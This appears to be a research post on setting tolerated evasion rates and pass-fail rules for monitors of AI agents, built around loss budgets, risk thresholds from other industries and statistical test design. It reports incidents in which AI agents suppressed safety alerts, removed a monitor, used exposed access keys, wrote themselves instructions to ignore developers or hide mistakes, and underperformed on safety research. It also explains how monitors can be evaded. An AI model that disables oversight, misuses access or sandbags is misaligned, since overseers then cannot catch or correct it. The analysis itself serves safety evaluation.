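Controllability could help a developer decide whether to retest sooner, because it is easier to measure than evasion in long agent runs, but it can't replace an evasion rate. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that controllability scores on current tests depend partly on whether a model can depart from its usual way of starting its reasoning. A model could therefore score low because of that habit, even if it can hide its reasoning in other ways. The paper also found that the relationship between controllability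 and monitorability varied from test to test.

Controllability scores can also differ greatly between tests. AISI's test gave 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, much higher than OpenAI's figures at matched length, although both tests showed a large increase. A developer should therefore compare scores only within the same test. A sharp rise is a good reason to measure the evasion rate again, but a low score does not justify skipping the measurement.

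## How should the tolerated rate fall as the possible harm rises?

The tolerated evasion rate should fall at least in proportion to the harm that a run the monitor misses could do, so if the possible harm is a hundred times greater, the rate should be at most a hundredth as high. There is a good case for lowering it faster when the damage would be irreparable. The tolerated rate also depends on how often the model attempts harm in real use, and different assumptions about that can change it by a factor of 100,000.

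### Deriving the pass mark from a loss budget

A developer can start with the average yearly loss it is willing to accept from side tasks that the monitor misses. The expected loss is a product of five numbers:

expected yearly loss = N × a × s × e × H

N is the number of runs per year, a is the attempt rate, s is the chance that an attempted side task succeeds, e is the evasion rate, and H is the harm from one undetected success. If the loss has to stay within a budget B, then:

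e ≤ B ÷ (N × a × s × H)

Suppose a service handles a million runs a year, rather than the million a day in the earlier example. The model attempts a harmful side task in 1 of every 100,000 runs and succeeds half the time, so it makes ten attempts a year and succeeds in five. With a budget of $1 million, the developer can afford an average loss of $200,000 per success.

| Harm per undetected success | Pass mark | Expected frequency of an undetected success |
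|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | Once a year |
| $100 million | 0.2% | Once a century |
| $10 billion | 0.002% | Once in 10,000 years |

Each row uses the whole budget of $1 million a year. If all three harm tiers had five successes a year, the developer would expect to lose $3 million a year. Splitting the budget evenly would lower the pass marks to about 6.7%, 0.067% and 0.00067%. A developer could instead give more of the budget to the tier where a low evasion rate is hardest to achieve.

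The pass mark also depends on how much people use the model. If usage grows tenfold to ten million runs a year and nothing else changes, every pass mark falls to a tenth of its old value. A model that passed at launch could therefore fail a year later only because people use it more.

The evasion rate in the formula is the share of completed side tasks that go undetected. The share of all runs that end in an undetected success already includes the success rate, s, so comparing it with these pass marks would count s twice and make the test too lenient by a factor of two. Setting s to 1, which halves each pass mark, is the cautious choice because a model that fails side tasks in a test may still complete them in real use.

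For small harms, the formula can give a pass mark above 100%. At $100,000 of harm per success, for example, it gives 200%, which means the budget would cover every successful side task even without a monitor.

### Harm that detection does not prevent

The basic formula assumes that a flagged run does no damage. In practice, some harm may occur before anyone stops the run. If D is the average harm from a successful side task that the monitor does flag, the pass mark becomes:

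e ≤ (B ÷ (N × a × s) − D) ÷ (H − D)

In the example, B ÷ (N × a × s) is the affordable $200,000. Suppose a flagged run does 0.1% of the full damage before it stops. For the $1 million harm, that is $1,000, and the pass mark falls only from 20% to 19.9%. For the $100 million harm, it is $100,000, which halves the pass mark to 0.1%. For the $10 billion harm, it is $10 million, so even a monitor that missed nothing would leave an expected loss of $50 million a year, and no pass mark can meet the budget. The developer would have to stop runs sooner or prevent the damage some other way.

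In practice, a model's misbehavior can go undiscovered for weeks. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, gives dates for two incidents at OpenAI in 2026. One internal model used access keys it found exposed in public code repositories, and the company discovered this ten days later. Another wrote instructions into its own working summaries to ignore developers' messages, and OpenAI took about three weeks to discover this. Only one of the exposed keys worked, and it gave access only to metadata. But a side task that could do $10 billion of damage might finish within minutes, before the company discovered it.

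Unmonitored runs add to the loss as well. If a share u of runs is unmonitored and attempts are equally common in them, the effective evasion rate is:

u + (1 − u) × e

If 1% of runs are unmonitored, the effective evasion rate is at least 1%, however good the monitor is. That is five times the pass mark for the $100 million harm. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents have several times started unmonitored deployments, even though the company was monitoring the agents themselves. OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short.

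### Choosing the harm figure

A harm tier needs a single value for H, and an average that leaves out a rare disaster can mislead. Suppose a side task usually costs $1 million but causes a $10 billion loss once in 1,000 successes. Its average harm is about $11 million, of which $10 million comes from the rare case. The pass mark is therefore 1.8%, not the 20% that a harm of $1 million would give. If the developer can't estimate how often the rare case occurs, using the worst-case harm is safer.

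Published severity scales are a starting point. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines six levels of harm, measured in deaths, dollars and displaced jobs, with wider gaps between the higher levels. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends graded scales with bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100.

If one tier covers harms from $1 million to $100 million and the developer bases its pass mark on the top value, that pass mark is 100 times stricter than the budget requires for the mildest side tasks. With tiers that each span a factor of ten, it is at most ten times stricter, but the developer has twice as many tiers to test.

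OpenAI's safety framework already has something like a top tier. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). In the example, a $200 billion harm would have a pass mark of one in a million. But OpenAI doesn't say what probability of severe harm it would accept, and its framework scored only 10% in that evaluation for stating risk tolerance in terms of scenarios and probabilities.

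### Is proportional scaling strict enough?

The basic formula is risk-neutral. It treats a $1 million loss every year and a $10 billion loss once in 10,000 years as equally bad, because the average is the same. That might suit an insurer with thousands of unrelated risks, but a company that a $10 billion loss would bankrupt has reason to consider the rare loss worse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes an existing way to account for this, called risk-bearing capacity, which limits risk based on what an organization can absorb without endangering its stability.

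H should count harm to everyone, though, including damage the developer couldn't pay for. A developer with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, whether the damage is $10 billion or $1 trillion, and the public would bear the rest.

#### The Dutch limit on large accidents

Regulators of dangerous industries often draw a line on a graph of the number of deaths in an accident against the yearly probability of at least that many. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that such a line has a base point C, the limit for one death, and a slope α:

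probability of n or more deaths per year ≤ C ÷ nᵅ

A slope of 1 is risk-neutral. With a slope of 2, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be 100 times less likely. According to *Flood risk evaluation*, the Netherlands uses a slope of 2 and a base point of 1 in 1,000 for each industrial installation, and the usual justification is the public's aversion to accidents with many deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* follows the same line, allowing a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths.

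A developer can add the same kind of aversion to the loss budget by choosing a reference harm H₀, above which the pass mark falls faster:

e ≤ B ÷ (N × a × s × H) × (H₀ ÷ H)ᵅ⁻¹

With H₀ at $1 million, the pass marks are:

| Harm | Slope 1 | Slope 1.5 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| $100 million | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500 million |

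The choice of reference harm, the level at which the extra strictness begins, matters almost as much as the slope. Raising it from $1 million to $100 million makes the slope-2 pass mark for the $10 billion harm 100 times more lenient, at 1 in 5 million.

A slope of 2 is hard to defend if every death matters equally. The Dutch line permits 0.0001 expected deaths per year (the number of deaths times the permitted probability) for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 0.000001 for one that kills 1,000, which in effect gives each death in the larger accident 100 times the weight.

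Irreversibility and uncertainty are better reasons for a steep line than public dread. Nobody can correct a policy after an irreversible disaster, and estimates of the largest harms are the least reliable. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger safety margin for harms that are more consequential and harder to reverse. This supports lowering the tolerated rate in proportion to the harm when people can repair or compensate for the losses, and more steeply when they can't, rather than using a slope of 2 throughout.

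#### Other industries disagree widely

Copying another industry's limit doesn't settle the question, because the limits vary so much. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Applied to the example's five successes a year, these limits give very different pass marks:

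| Source of the limit | Acceptable yearly probability of 1,000 deaths | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| British transport of dangerous substances | 1 in a million | 1 in 5 million |
| Dutch industrial line | 1 in a billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| Swiss installations and tunnels | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 500 billion |

All three limits are far below any rate a developer could establish by counting misses. If a single missed run could kill 1,000 people, a developer would need another safeguard besides the monitor to meet even the most lenient limit.

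The Dutch line is also hard to apply to AI models because it covers one installation at a fixed site, and it is unclear what counts as an installation for a model. If each customer's use counted separately, a thousand customers would get a thousand risk allowances, even though the same flaw could affect all of them. Applying one limit to all use of the model worldwide would avoid this.

### What aviation's severity classes can teach

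Aviation has a well-known scale of its own. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives approximate upper limits on how often a failure may occur:

| Class of failure | Effect on people | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people besides the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
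| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

Each class has a limit 100 times stricter than the one before, but the scale isn't necessarily risk-averse in the Dutch sense. If a typical hazardous failure killed 2 people and a typical catastrophic one killed 200, the limit would fall by the same factor as the deaths rose.

The catastrophic limit came from dividing up a risk budget rather than from judging how bad a crash is. When British regulators certified Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems combined. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the budget equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. A developer that sets a separate pass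 mark for each way of causing the same harm should divide its risk budget the same way.

But 10⁻⁹ itself would be the wrong pass mark, because aviation's figure is the frequency of the whole failure, while an evasion rate is the chance that one safeguard fails after the model has attempted and completed a side task. In the risk-neutral example, a side task that does $10 billion of harm succeeds undetected once in 10 billion runs, even though the pass mark is only 1 in 50,000.

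Aviation also forbids some designs regardless of their estimated probability of failure. The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with very narrow exceptions, and it applies its probability limits only to "statistically controllable" hazards. Aircraft certification therefore uses both of the methods that the 2025 paper *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* distinguishes. Deterministic safety analysis gives a yes-or-no answer, while probabilistic analysis gives a risk estimate to compare with a preset tolerance.

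An AI catastrophe arguably already takes two failures, a harmful attempt by the model and a miss by the monitor, but these are not independent, because a capable model could choose to act when the monitor is weakest. The FAA expects manufacturers to check for this kind of common cause before they multiply probabilities. For a side task that could do $10 billion of damage, the aviation approach would be to require a separate barrier before calculating the pass mark.

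Decades of experience also support the aviation limits. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under the combined rules have proved acceptably safe in service. It warns that a calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. Developers replace AI models within months, so no model builds up a comparable record.

### How much a risk threshold should decide

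Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions about AI models without determining them, mainly because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, nobody fully understands why the models fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know about the models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A pass mark of 0.2% is therefore only as reliable as the least reliable number in the formula, however precise it looks.

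Koessler and colleagues still see value in setting thresholds beforehand, because a company that has already measured a risk has a strong incentive to call it acceptable. But with the threshold fixed, the company has an incentive to underestimate the risk instead. In the loss-budget formula, halving the assumed attempt rate doubles the tolerated evasion rate, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the lower figure is an honest estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a risk into parts and having different assessors estimate each one. That would suit this formula well, since the person who estimates the attempt rate doesn't need to know the harm or the measured evasion rate.

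They also describe a system with two thresholds, which many industries use. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For the $100 million harm, a developer might refuse release above 0.2% and keep improving the monitor until the rate falls below 0.02%. This would discourage the developer from stopping work as soon as the rate falls below 0.2%.

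Later research finds that AI companies have made little use of such methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that they mostly rely on capability thresholds, which show that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. It also describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions that involve high uncertainty and hard-to-quantify harms. A loss budget has the same weakness, because someone has to put a price on deaths or social disruption, or set separate budgets for them.

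The $1 million budget in the example is arbitrary, and it isn't obvious that a developer should choose the real figure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI should come from public deliberation, and says that no major jurisdiction has set them. It cites aviation's 10⁻⁹ as a product of expert consensus. The Concorde history suggests that such a number can begin as a rough estimate and still be useful if regulators publish the reasoning and check the results.

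### Estimating the attempt rate

A developer can count its runs and measure the evasion rate in tests, but it can't directly observe how often a deployed model attempts a side task, because some attempts go unnoticed. The obvious estimate is the number of attempts that the monitor flags. This leaves out exactly the cases that the monitor misses, so the developer has to correct it:

estimated attempts = confirmed real flags ÷ recall

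Suppose reviewers confirm ten real attempts among the flags from a million runs.

| Recall in real use | Estimated attempts | Attempt rate | Pass mark for a $100 million harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 20 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 500 | 50 in 100,000 | 0.004% |

A recall of 2% is plausible. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade detection, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught 2.1% of its deliberate underperformance on coding tasks.

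Correcting for missed attempts by dividing by the monitor's recall hardly changes the estimate if recall in real use matches a good test result. A monitor with an evasion rate of 0.2%, for example, catches 99.8% of completed side tasks. The correction is large only when the monitor does much worse in real use than in the test, and then the developer doesn't know what recall to divide by. The correction also can't account for a kind of attempt that the monitor never catches, because those attempts produce no flags.

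A second monitor can help estimate roughly how many attempts the monitors miss. Suppose one monitor flags 40 real attempts, another flags 30, and 20 are flagged by both. The second monitor caught half of the first one's 40, which suggests a recall of 50%. Its 30 flags would then imply about 60 attempts in total, ten more than the two monitors found together. If the monitors tend to miss the same attempts, the true number is higher. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs avoids that problem, but showing that the attempt rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs with no attempts. The reviewers would also have to recognize every attempt they read.

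#### What a clean simulation can support

Zero flags for a behavior doesn't justify assuming an attempt rate of zero. None of Astra's 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks was for a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says its monitor has only reported such a plan by mistake or in artificial tests.

If a monitor flags nothing in a simulation of 54,218 independent tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the attempt rate of about 5.5 per 100,000, assuming the monitor catches every attempt. The bound doubles to 11 per 100,000 if the monitor catches 50% of attempts, and rises to about 276 per 100,000 if it catches 2%. A simulation of this size therefore can't support the example's assumed attempt rate of 1 in 100,000, because even the lowest bound is more than five times that rate.

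The attempt rate also varies with the type of harm. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, under the default rules for asking users' permission, Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.5% of cases and took no destructive actions. In the coding simulation, Astra received fewer flags overall than GPT-5.6 Sol but more for searching for credentials. A single attempt rate for all misbehavior could therefore be too high for one harm tier and too low for another.

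The pass mark also depends on how often a model attempts an attack, which varies with circumstances. In the simulated cyberattack test by Britain's AI Security Institute, clearer instructions about internet use reduced Astra's out-of-scope attacks from 12% of runs to 0.4%. This thirtyfold drop in the attempt rate changes the pass mark by the same factor.

#### Evidence that the rate is not zero

In the first of the two October 2026 cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring, a researcher told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, while searching it. Help Net Security reports that the agent first decided this instruction didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and a subagent warned against silencing them. The agent then reversed its decision and suppressed the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody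 received them.

In the second case, an Astra agent removed a monitor while copying existing code, although another agent had told it never to disable monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the cases to October 3 and 6 and quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them".

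According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, in which a model pursues its assigned task too stubbornly. The behavior may therefore not have been an attempt to escape oversight.

An agent that disables a monitor through overeagerness can do as much damage as one that does so deliberately, so the loss budget should count both in the attempt rate. But they may have different evasion rates, because an overeager agent has no particular reason to hide what it does. Suppose nine in ten attempts come from overeagerness and evade the monitor 0.3% of the time, and the other tenth are deliberate and evade it 7% of the time. The average evasion rate is about 1%, but the deliberate attempts account for 72% of the misses, so they can cause most of the loss even when they are a small share of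 attempts.

The October cases show that the attempt rate is above zero, but not how high it is. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI warned when it published six earlier incidents in September that individual reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs. One of the reports did include a rate. According to Mediafax, models told themselves to hide mistakes or misaligned behavior in 2.15% of monitored working summaries during GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27% during Astra's. The Astra figure is 270 times the example's attempt rate, though it counts summaries rather than runs and mostly concerns much smaller harms. It also depends on what the monitor could detect, so part of the drop from Sol to Astra could be due to worse detection.

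### Should a developer assume that the model always attempts harm?

A cautious developer could set the attempt rate to 1, which assumes the model tries a harmful side task in every run. The main argument for this is that monitoring exists partly in case the alignment evidence is wrong, so that evidence shouldn't justify a lenient pass mark.

A small chance that the model is badly misaligned can also outweigh a low measured rate. Suppose the developer is 99% confident that the model attempts harm in 1 of 100,000 runs, but there is a 1% chance that it attempts harm in all of them. The average attempt rate is then about 1%, a thousand times the measured rate. The measured rate has little effect on this average until the developer is about 99.999% confident in it.

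The next table shows how each assumption changes the pass mark, with the other inputs as before.

| Assumed attempt rate | $1 million harm | $100 million harm | $10 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Upper bound from 54,218 clean tasks, perfect recall | 1 in 28 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 280,000 |
| The same, with 2% recall | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 14 million |
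| 1% chance that the model always attempts | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| Always attempts | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5 billion |

One argument for using measured behavior is that no developer could show the evasion rate in the last row, 1 in 5 billion. The assumption would therefore block every model with access to anything valuable, including a model safer than the one people already use. Measured behavior also has some predictive value. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model, built tests from the observed failures, and found that improving the results on those tests led to safer behavior in real use. In the Astra simulation, OpenAI found that the model reasoned about being graded or monitored at almost the same rate as in production, which makes the simulation more credible.

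There is also a flaw in assuming that a model would attempt harm in every run for a whole year. Unless the monitor missed nearly everything, it would catch such a model almost immediately, and the developer could shut the model down. If each completed side task evades the monitor independently with probability e, the expected number of undetected successes before the first alarm is e ÷ (1 − e). The total loss then depends on how quickly the developer acts on the alarm. With a $1 million budget for the whole episode, the pass marks for a model that always attempts harm are roughly:

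| Time from first alarm to shutdown | $1 million harm | $100 million harm | $10 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 30 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Ten days | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 140 million |

If the developer shuts the model down as soon as it is caught, these pass marks are more lenient than those for a model that attempts harm ten times a year, because the original formula assumes that the developer keeps running the model after catching it. A fast response can therefore make up for a great deal of uncertainty about the attempt rate. OpenAI's staff, for example, have thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm after a highest-priority alert about internal training or testing.

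But this works only if misses are independent and the model attempts harm indiscriminately. If the model has found a blind spot that works every time, the monitor may never raise an alarm. A model that waits for a few good opportunities is more dangerous than one that tries constantly, because it combines a low attempt rate with a high evasion rate. Its record would look as good as a well-behaved model's.

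The number of attempts a developer should assume therefore depends on the harm tier. For harms around $1 million, a developer can reasonably use the upper bound of a measured attempt rate, corrected for missed cases. Some undetected losses will eventually come to light, and the developer can then tighten the pass mark. For harms around $10 billion, the first undetected success could be the disaster itself, so the developer should assume that the model will try at least once, at a time it chooses. With one attempt, an expected-loss budget of $1 million requires an evasion rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, measured under the conditions most favorable to the model. A developer that can't show this needs a barrier that prevents the harm even when the monitor misses the attempt.

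## What would a complete pass-fail rule look like?

A complete rule fixes the monitor's false-positive rate first, then the test conditions, then the number of runs. It also commits the developer in advance to a response for every possible result. In the example below, the least harmful tier requires 14 clean runs, the middle tier 1,497, and the most harmful about 150,000. That many runs is impractical, so a model should get the most dangerous permissions only if something besides the monitor also prevents the harm.

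### An example with three tiers

A hypothetical developer wants to release a model that will do a million runs a year. The developer sorts side tasks into tiers by the permission the model would need to carry them out. It sets the pass marks with the loss-budget formula, using a budget of $1 million a year and five successful attempts a year for each tier.

| Tier | Permission | Harm per undetected success | Pass mark | Clean independent runs | Fewest different side tasks |
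|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit one customer's files | $1 million | 20% | 14 | 5 |
| 2 | Change software that many customers use | $100 million | 0.2% | 1,497 | 450 |
| 3 | Operate equipment on a power grid | $10 billion | 0.002% | about 150,000 | about 45,000 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same side task. Its values are minimums, no matter how many times the model repeats each task.

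The developer starts with false alarms. Its reviewers can investigate 5,000 a year, which allows a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It scores 2,000 honest runs, sets the alarm level at the tenth-highest score and checks that level on 2,000 fresh honest runs. If the monitor flags 10 of the fresh runs, the measured rate is on target, but the upper bound on the true rate is 0.85%, or 8,500 false alarms a year. The developer should know before release how it would handle that many.

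The 0.5% false-alarm rate has to apply to whole runs rather than to each step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. If a monitor checked 100 steps and had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each, it would flag 39% of honest runs.

The false-alarm rate can also shift when the monitor runs on new data. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, one monitor's alarm level was set to give 5% false alarms, but the monitor produced 26.5% in the evaluation. A similar error here would mean about 26,500 false alarms a year, so the rule requires checking the rate again in the first weeks of real use.

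The model does the side tasks under three conditions: with no mention of monitoring, with a notice that it is monitored, and with an instruction to evade the monitor. The developer runs each condition at every reasoning setting that customers will have. Before looking at any evasion results, the developer freezes the model version, monitor, alarm level, side tasks and number of runs.

Testing three conditions takes 42 runs for tier 1 and 4,491 for tier 2, before any safety margin for untested conditions. Repeating side tasks raises these totals. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task, tier 2 needs 554 side tasks and 5,540 runs in each condition. A large developer could do this, though it is a lot of work.

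### The tier that testing cannot pass

In tier 3, writing the side tasks and grading the runs would be bigger obstacles than the computing cost, which would be $9 million for 450,000 runs at $20 each. Writing 45,000 different side tasks, at one working day each, would take about 180 person-years. The grading would have to be almost perfect, because one false report of an unnoticed success would make a model fail a test that allows no misses. If the grader made that error once in 10,000 runs, a model that never evaded the monitor would appear to do so about 15 times in 150,000 runs.

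The simplest alternative is to withhold the permission. A model with no connection to the power grid can't damage it directly, whatever the monitor misses. The developer then has to show that the model can't get access another way, for instance by finding a password or persuading another agent to act for it.

OpenAI takes this approach during training, when it has the least confidence in a model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, behind sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

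If the product needs the permission, the developer can block the harmful action instead, for example with a separate control that rejects any command outside safe limits. If the developer is 99% confident that the control has no hole, an evasion rate of 0.2% on tier 3 side tasks would be enough, because 0.2% × 1% is 0.002%. Showing a rate of 0.2% takes 1,497 runs with no evasion, instead of 150,000. The developer would need evidence other than the monitor's results to justify the 99% confidence.

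Other evidence might also support a decision, such as evidence that the model cannot do the side task. That evidence is a weaker basis than a barrier if it comes from a previous model, or from tests in which the new model could have hidden its ability.

### Pass, test more or fail

A model passes a tier when the upper confidence bound is below the pass mark in every condition. It fails when the lower confidence bound (the lowest true rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence) is above the mark in any condition. Otherwise, the developer needs more evidence.

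| Result in one condition | Tier 1, 14 runs | Tier 2, 1,497 runs | Tier 3, 1,497 runs, no barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 misses | 0 misses | Impossible |
| Test more | 1 to 5 misses | 1 to 6 misses | 0 misses |
| Fail | 6 or more | 7 or more | 1 or more |

A small test can therefore fail a model in tier 3 but can't pass it. A single miss in 1,497 runs gives a lower bound of 0.0034%, which is above the 0.002% mark.

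A model whose result is "test more" doesn't get that tier's permission until it passes. If it still hasn't passed when the developer reaches the maximum number of runs set beforehand, the result counts as a fail. After a clear fail, more runs are pointless, and the developer has to improve the monitor, retrain the model or block the action.

A conditional release gives the model only the permissions for the tiers it has passed. A model that passes tier 1 but has one miss in tier 2 could edit a customer's files but not software that many customers use. The developer has to enforce this in the surrounding systems, because telling the model not to use a permission is a much weaker safeguard than withholding it.

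The developer could also limit how much people use the model. One miss in 1,497 runs gives an upper bound of 0.32% on the miss rate. The tolerated rate is higher when there are fewer runs, so that bound would be low enough for about 630,000 runs a year instead of a million. Other possible restrictions are fewer customers, fewer reasoning settings and an earlier retest.

OpenAI already releases models in stages, first for sandboxed research, then to employees, and then to customers. At each stage, it checks whether the combined protections suit the model's capabilities and access. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This resembles a "test more" outcome, although OpenAI has not published what results would have changed the decision.

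### Combining groups, retries and monitors

#### Many groups

As with test conditions, requiring a pass in every tier needs no statistical correction, because extra tests can't make a false release more likely.

Granting permissions one tier at a time removes this protection. If the model is too evasive in all three tiers, the chance that it wrongly gets at least one permission can reach 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

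Requiring a model to pass every group of side tasks also blocks many good models. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. With a real test, the chance could be much lower. A model whose true evasion rate is 0.02%, a tenth of the tier 2 threshold, passes the 1,497-run test 74% of the time, so it would pass ten such independent tests only 5% of the time.

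Planning larger tests that allow a few misses solves this problem. With about 3,880 runs and up to three misses allowed in each group, the same model passes any given test 99% of the time and all ten tests 92% of the time.

#### Repeated attempts

Retesting a model after it fails makes a false pass more likely. A model whose true evasion rate is exactly at the pass mark has a 5% chance of passing one test but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The same is true if the developer trains three equally evasive versions and releases whichever passes.

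A developer that wants three tries should divide the 5% among them, so that each tier 2 test takes 2,046 clean runs instead of 1,497. If the model, monitor and conditions haven't changed, the developer should also count the earlier results. For example, four misses in the first 1,497 runs and none in the second 1,497 would pass if the developer reported only the second test, but the pooled upper bound is 0.31%, above the 0.2% mark.

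#### Layered monitors

Developers can't find the combined miss rate of layered monitors by multiplying their individual rates if the monitors may miss the same cases. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of cases when it monitored actions alone and 51% when it also saw the reasoning. Multiplying these rates gives 9.7%, but if every case missed on the actions alone was also missed with the reasoning, the two monitors together would still miss 19%.

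Monitors from different model families might share fewer blind spots, but outside testers can't always use them. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Multiple monitors can also miss the same behavior because the record lacks the evidence they need. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of how Astra added unnecessary steps and abandoned working solutions in safety research. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought showed no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment. A second monitor reading the same record might well have missed it too.

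OpenAI investigated by comparing Astra's results on matched tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as capabilities research. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The case still shows why a check that doesn't depend on reading the model's record is useful.

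The correct way to measure the evasion rate of layered monitors is to run all of them on the same completed side tasks and count the runs that none of them flags. A second layer can lower the evasion rate, but showing that the rate meets a given pass mark takes as many runs as it would for a single monitor.

### Schulz's two-part criterion

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes a different structure for the argument. The developer has to show that:

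1. the model can't carry out the dangerous task without its chain of thought;
2. a monitor can detect any dangerous ability that the chain of thought gives it.

The argument requires only that the model can't do the necessary dangerous reasoning without the monitor detecting it. The chain of thought doesn't have to be a complete or accurate account of the model's thinking.

Schulz gives no permitted miss rate or tolerated false-alarm rate, but a developer could add them. In the example, half of all attempts succeed, so the 0.2% mark for tier 2 allows an unnoticed success in 0.1% of attempts. The developer could divide this equally between the two parts:

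| Part | Limit | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Success without written reasoning | 0.05% of attempts | 7,376 failed attempts |
| Misses when the model reasons in writing | 0.1% of completed side tasks, at a 0.5% false-positive rate | 3,688 flagged completions |

Both limits have to hold at once, so each test uses 97.5% confidence. This takes more runs than testing the monitor directly, but the developer can use more than a count of failures as evidence for the first part. If a model can't do even much simpler versions of a task without written reasoning, the developer has good reason to think the full task is far beyond it.

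Testing the first part is difficult. A model can reason in its answer instead of its chain of thought, which makes it look more capable without written reasoning than it is. Some models do better when meaningless filler text gives them room for extra computation, so a test without filler would understate their ability. A model might also underperform on purpose.

For the second part, Schulz argues that a widely used model should get every kind of help a prompt can provide, because it will probably encounter descriptions of concealment methods in real use. Reinforcement learning against a monitor raises a harder problem, because enough of it can teach models to evade the monitor completely. The developer therefore has to judge whether ordinary training has exerted similar pressure.

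The first part already fails for some tasks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra completed some simulated attacks with no written reasoning. For those attacks, the developer would need a monitor that reads actions or a barrier that blocks them.

OpenAI's November 2026 study suggests that this problem will grow. It examined controllability and a model's ability to work without a chain of thought, both indirect measures of monitorability. It found that training affects controllability, and that models work better without a chain of thought with some changes in architecture and when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better.

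In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and calls on all leading developers to publish figures for both. The link matters because developers want lower perplexity for its own sake, so a model can become harder to monitor without anyone having trained it to hide its reasoning.

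OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. The Russian business publication Инк reports that, in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. A rise in either measure is therefore a good reason to rerun the evasion test, but not enough on its own to fail a model.

### An absolute mark or no worse than the last model?

Shah and Dragan proposed a rule that each model be no worse than its predecessor. Developers can apply such a rule even when they can't agree on a standard test, because each developer can compare two of its own models on the same tasks.

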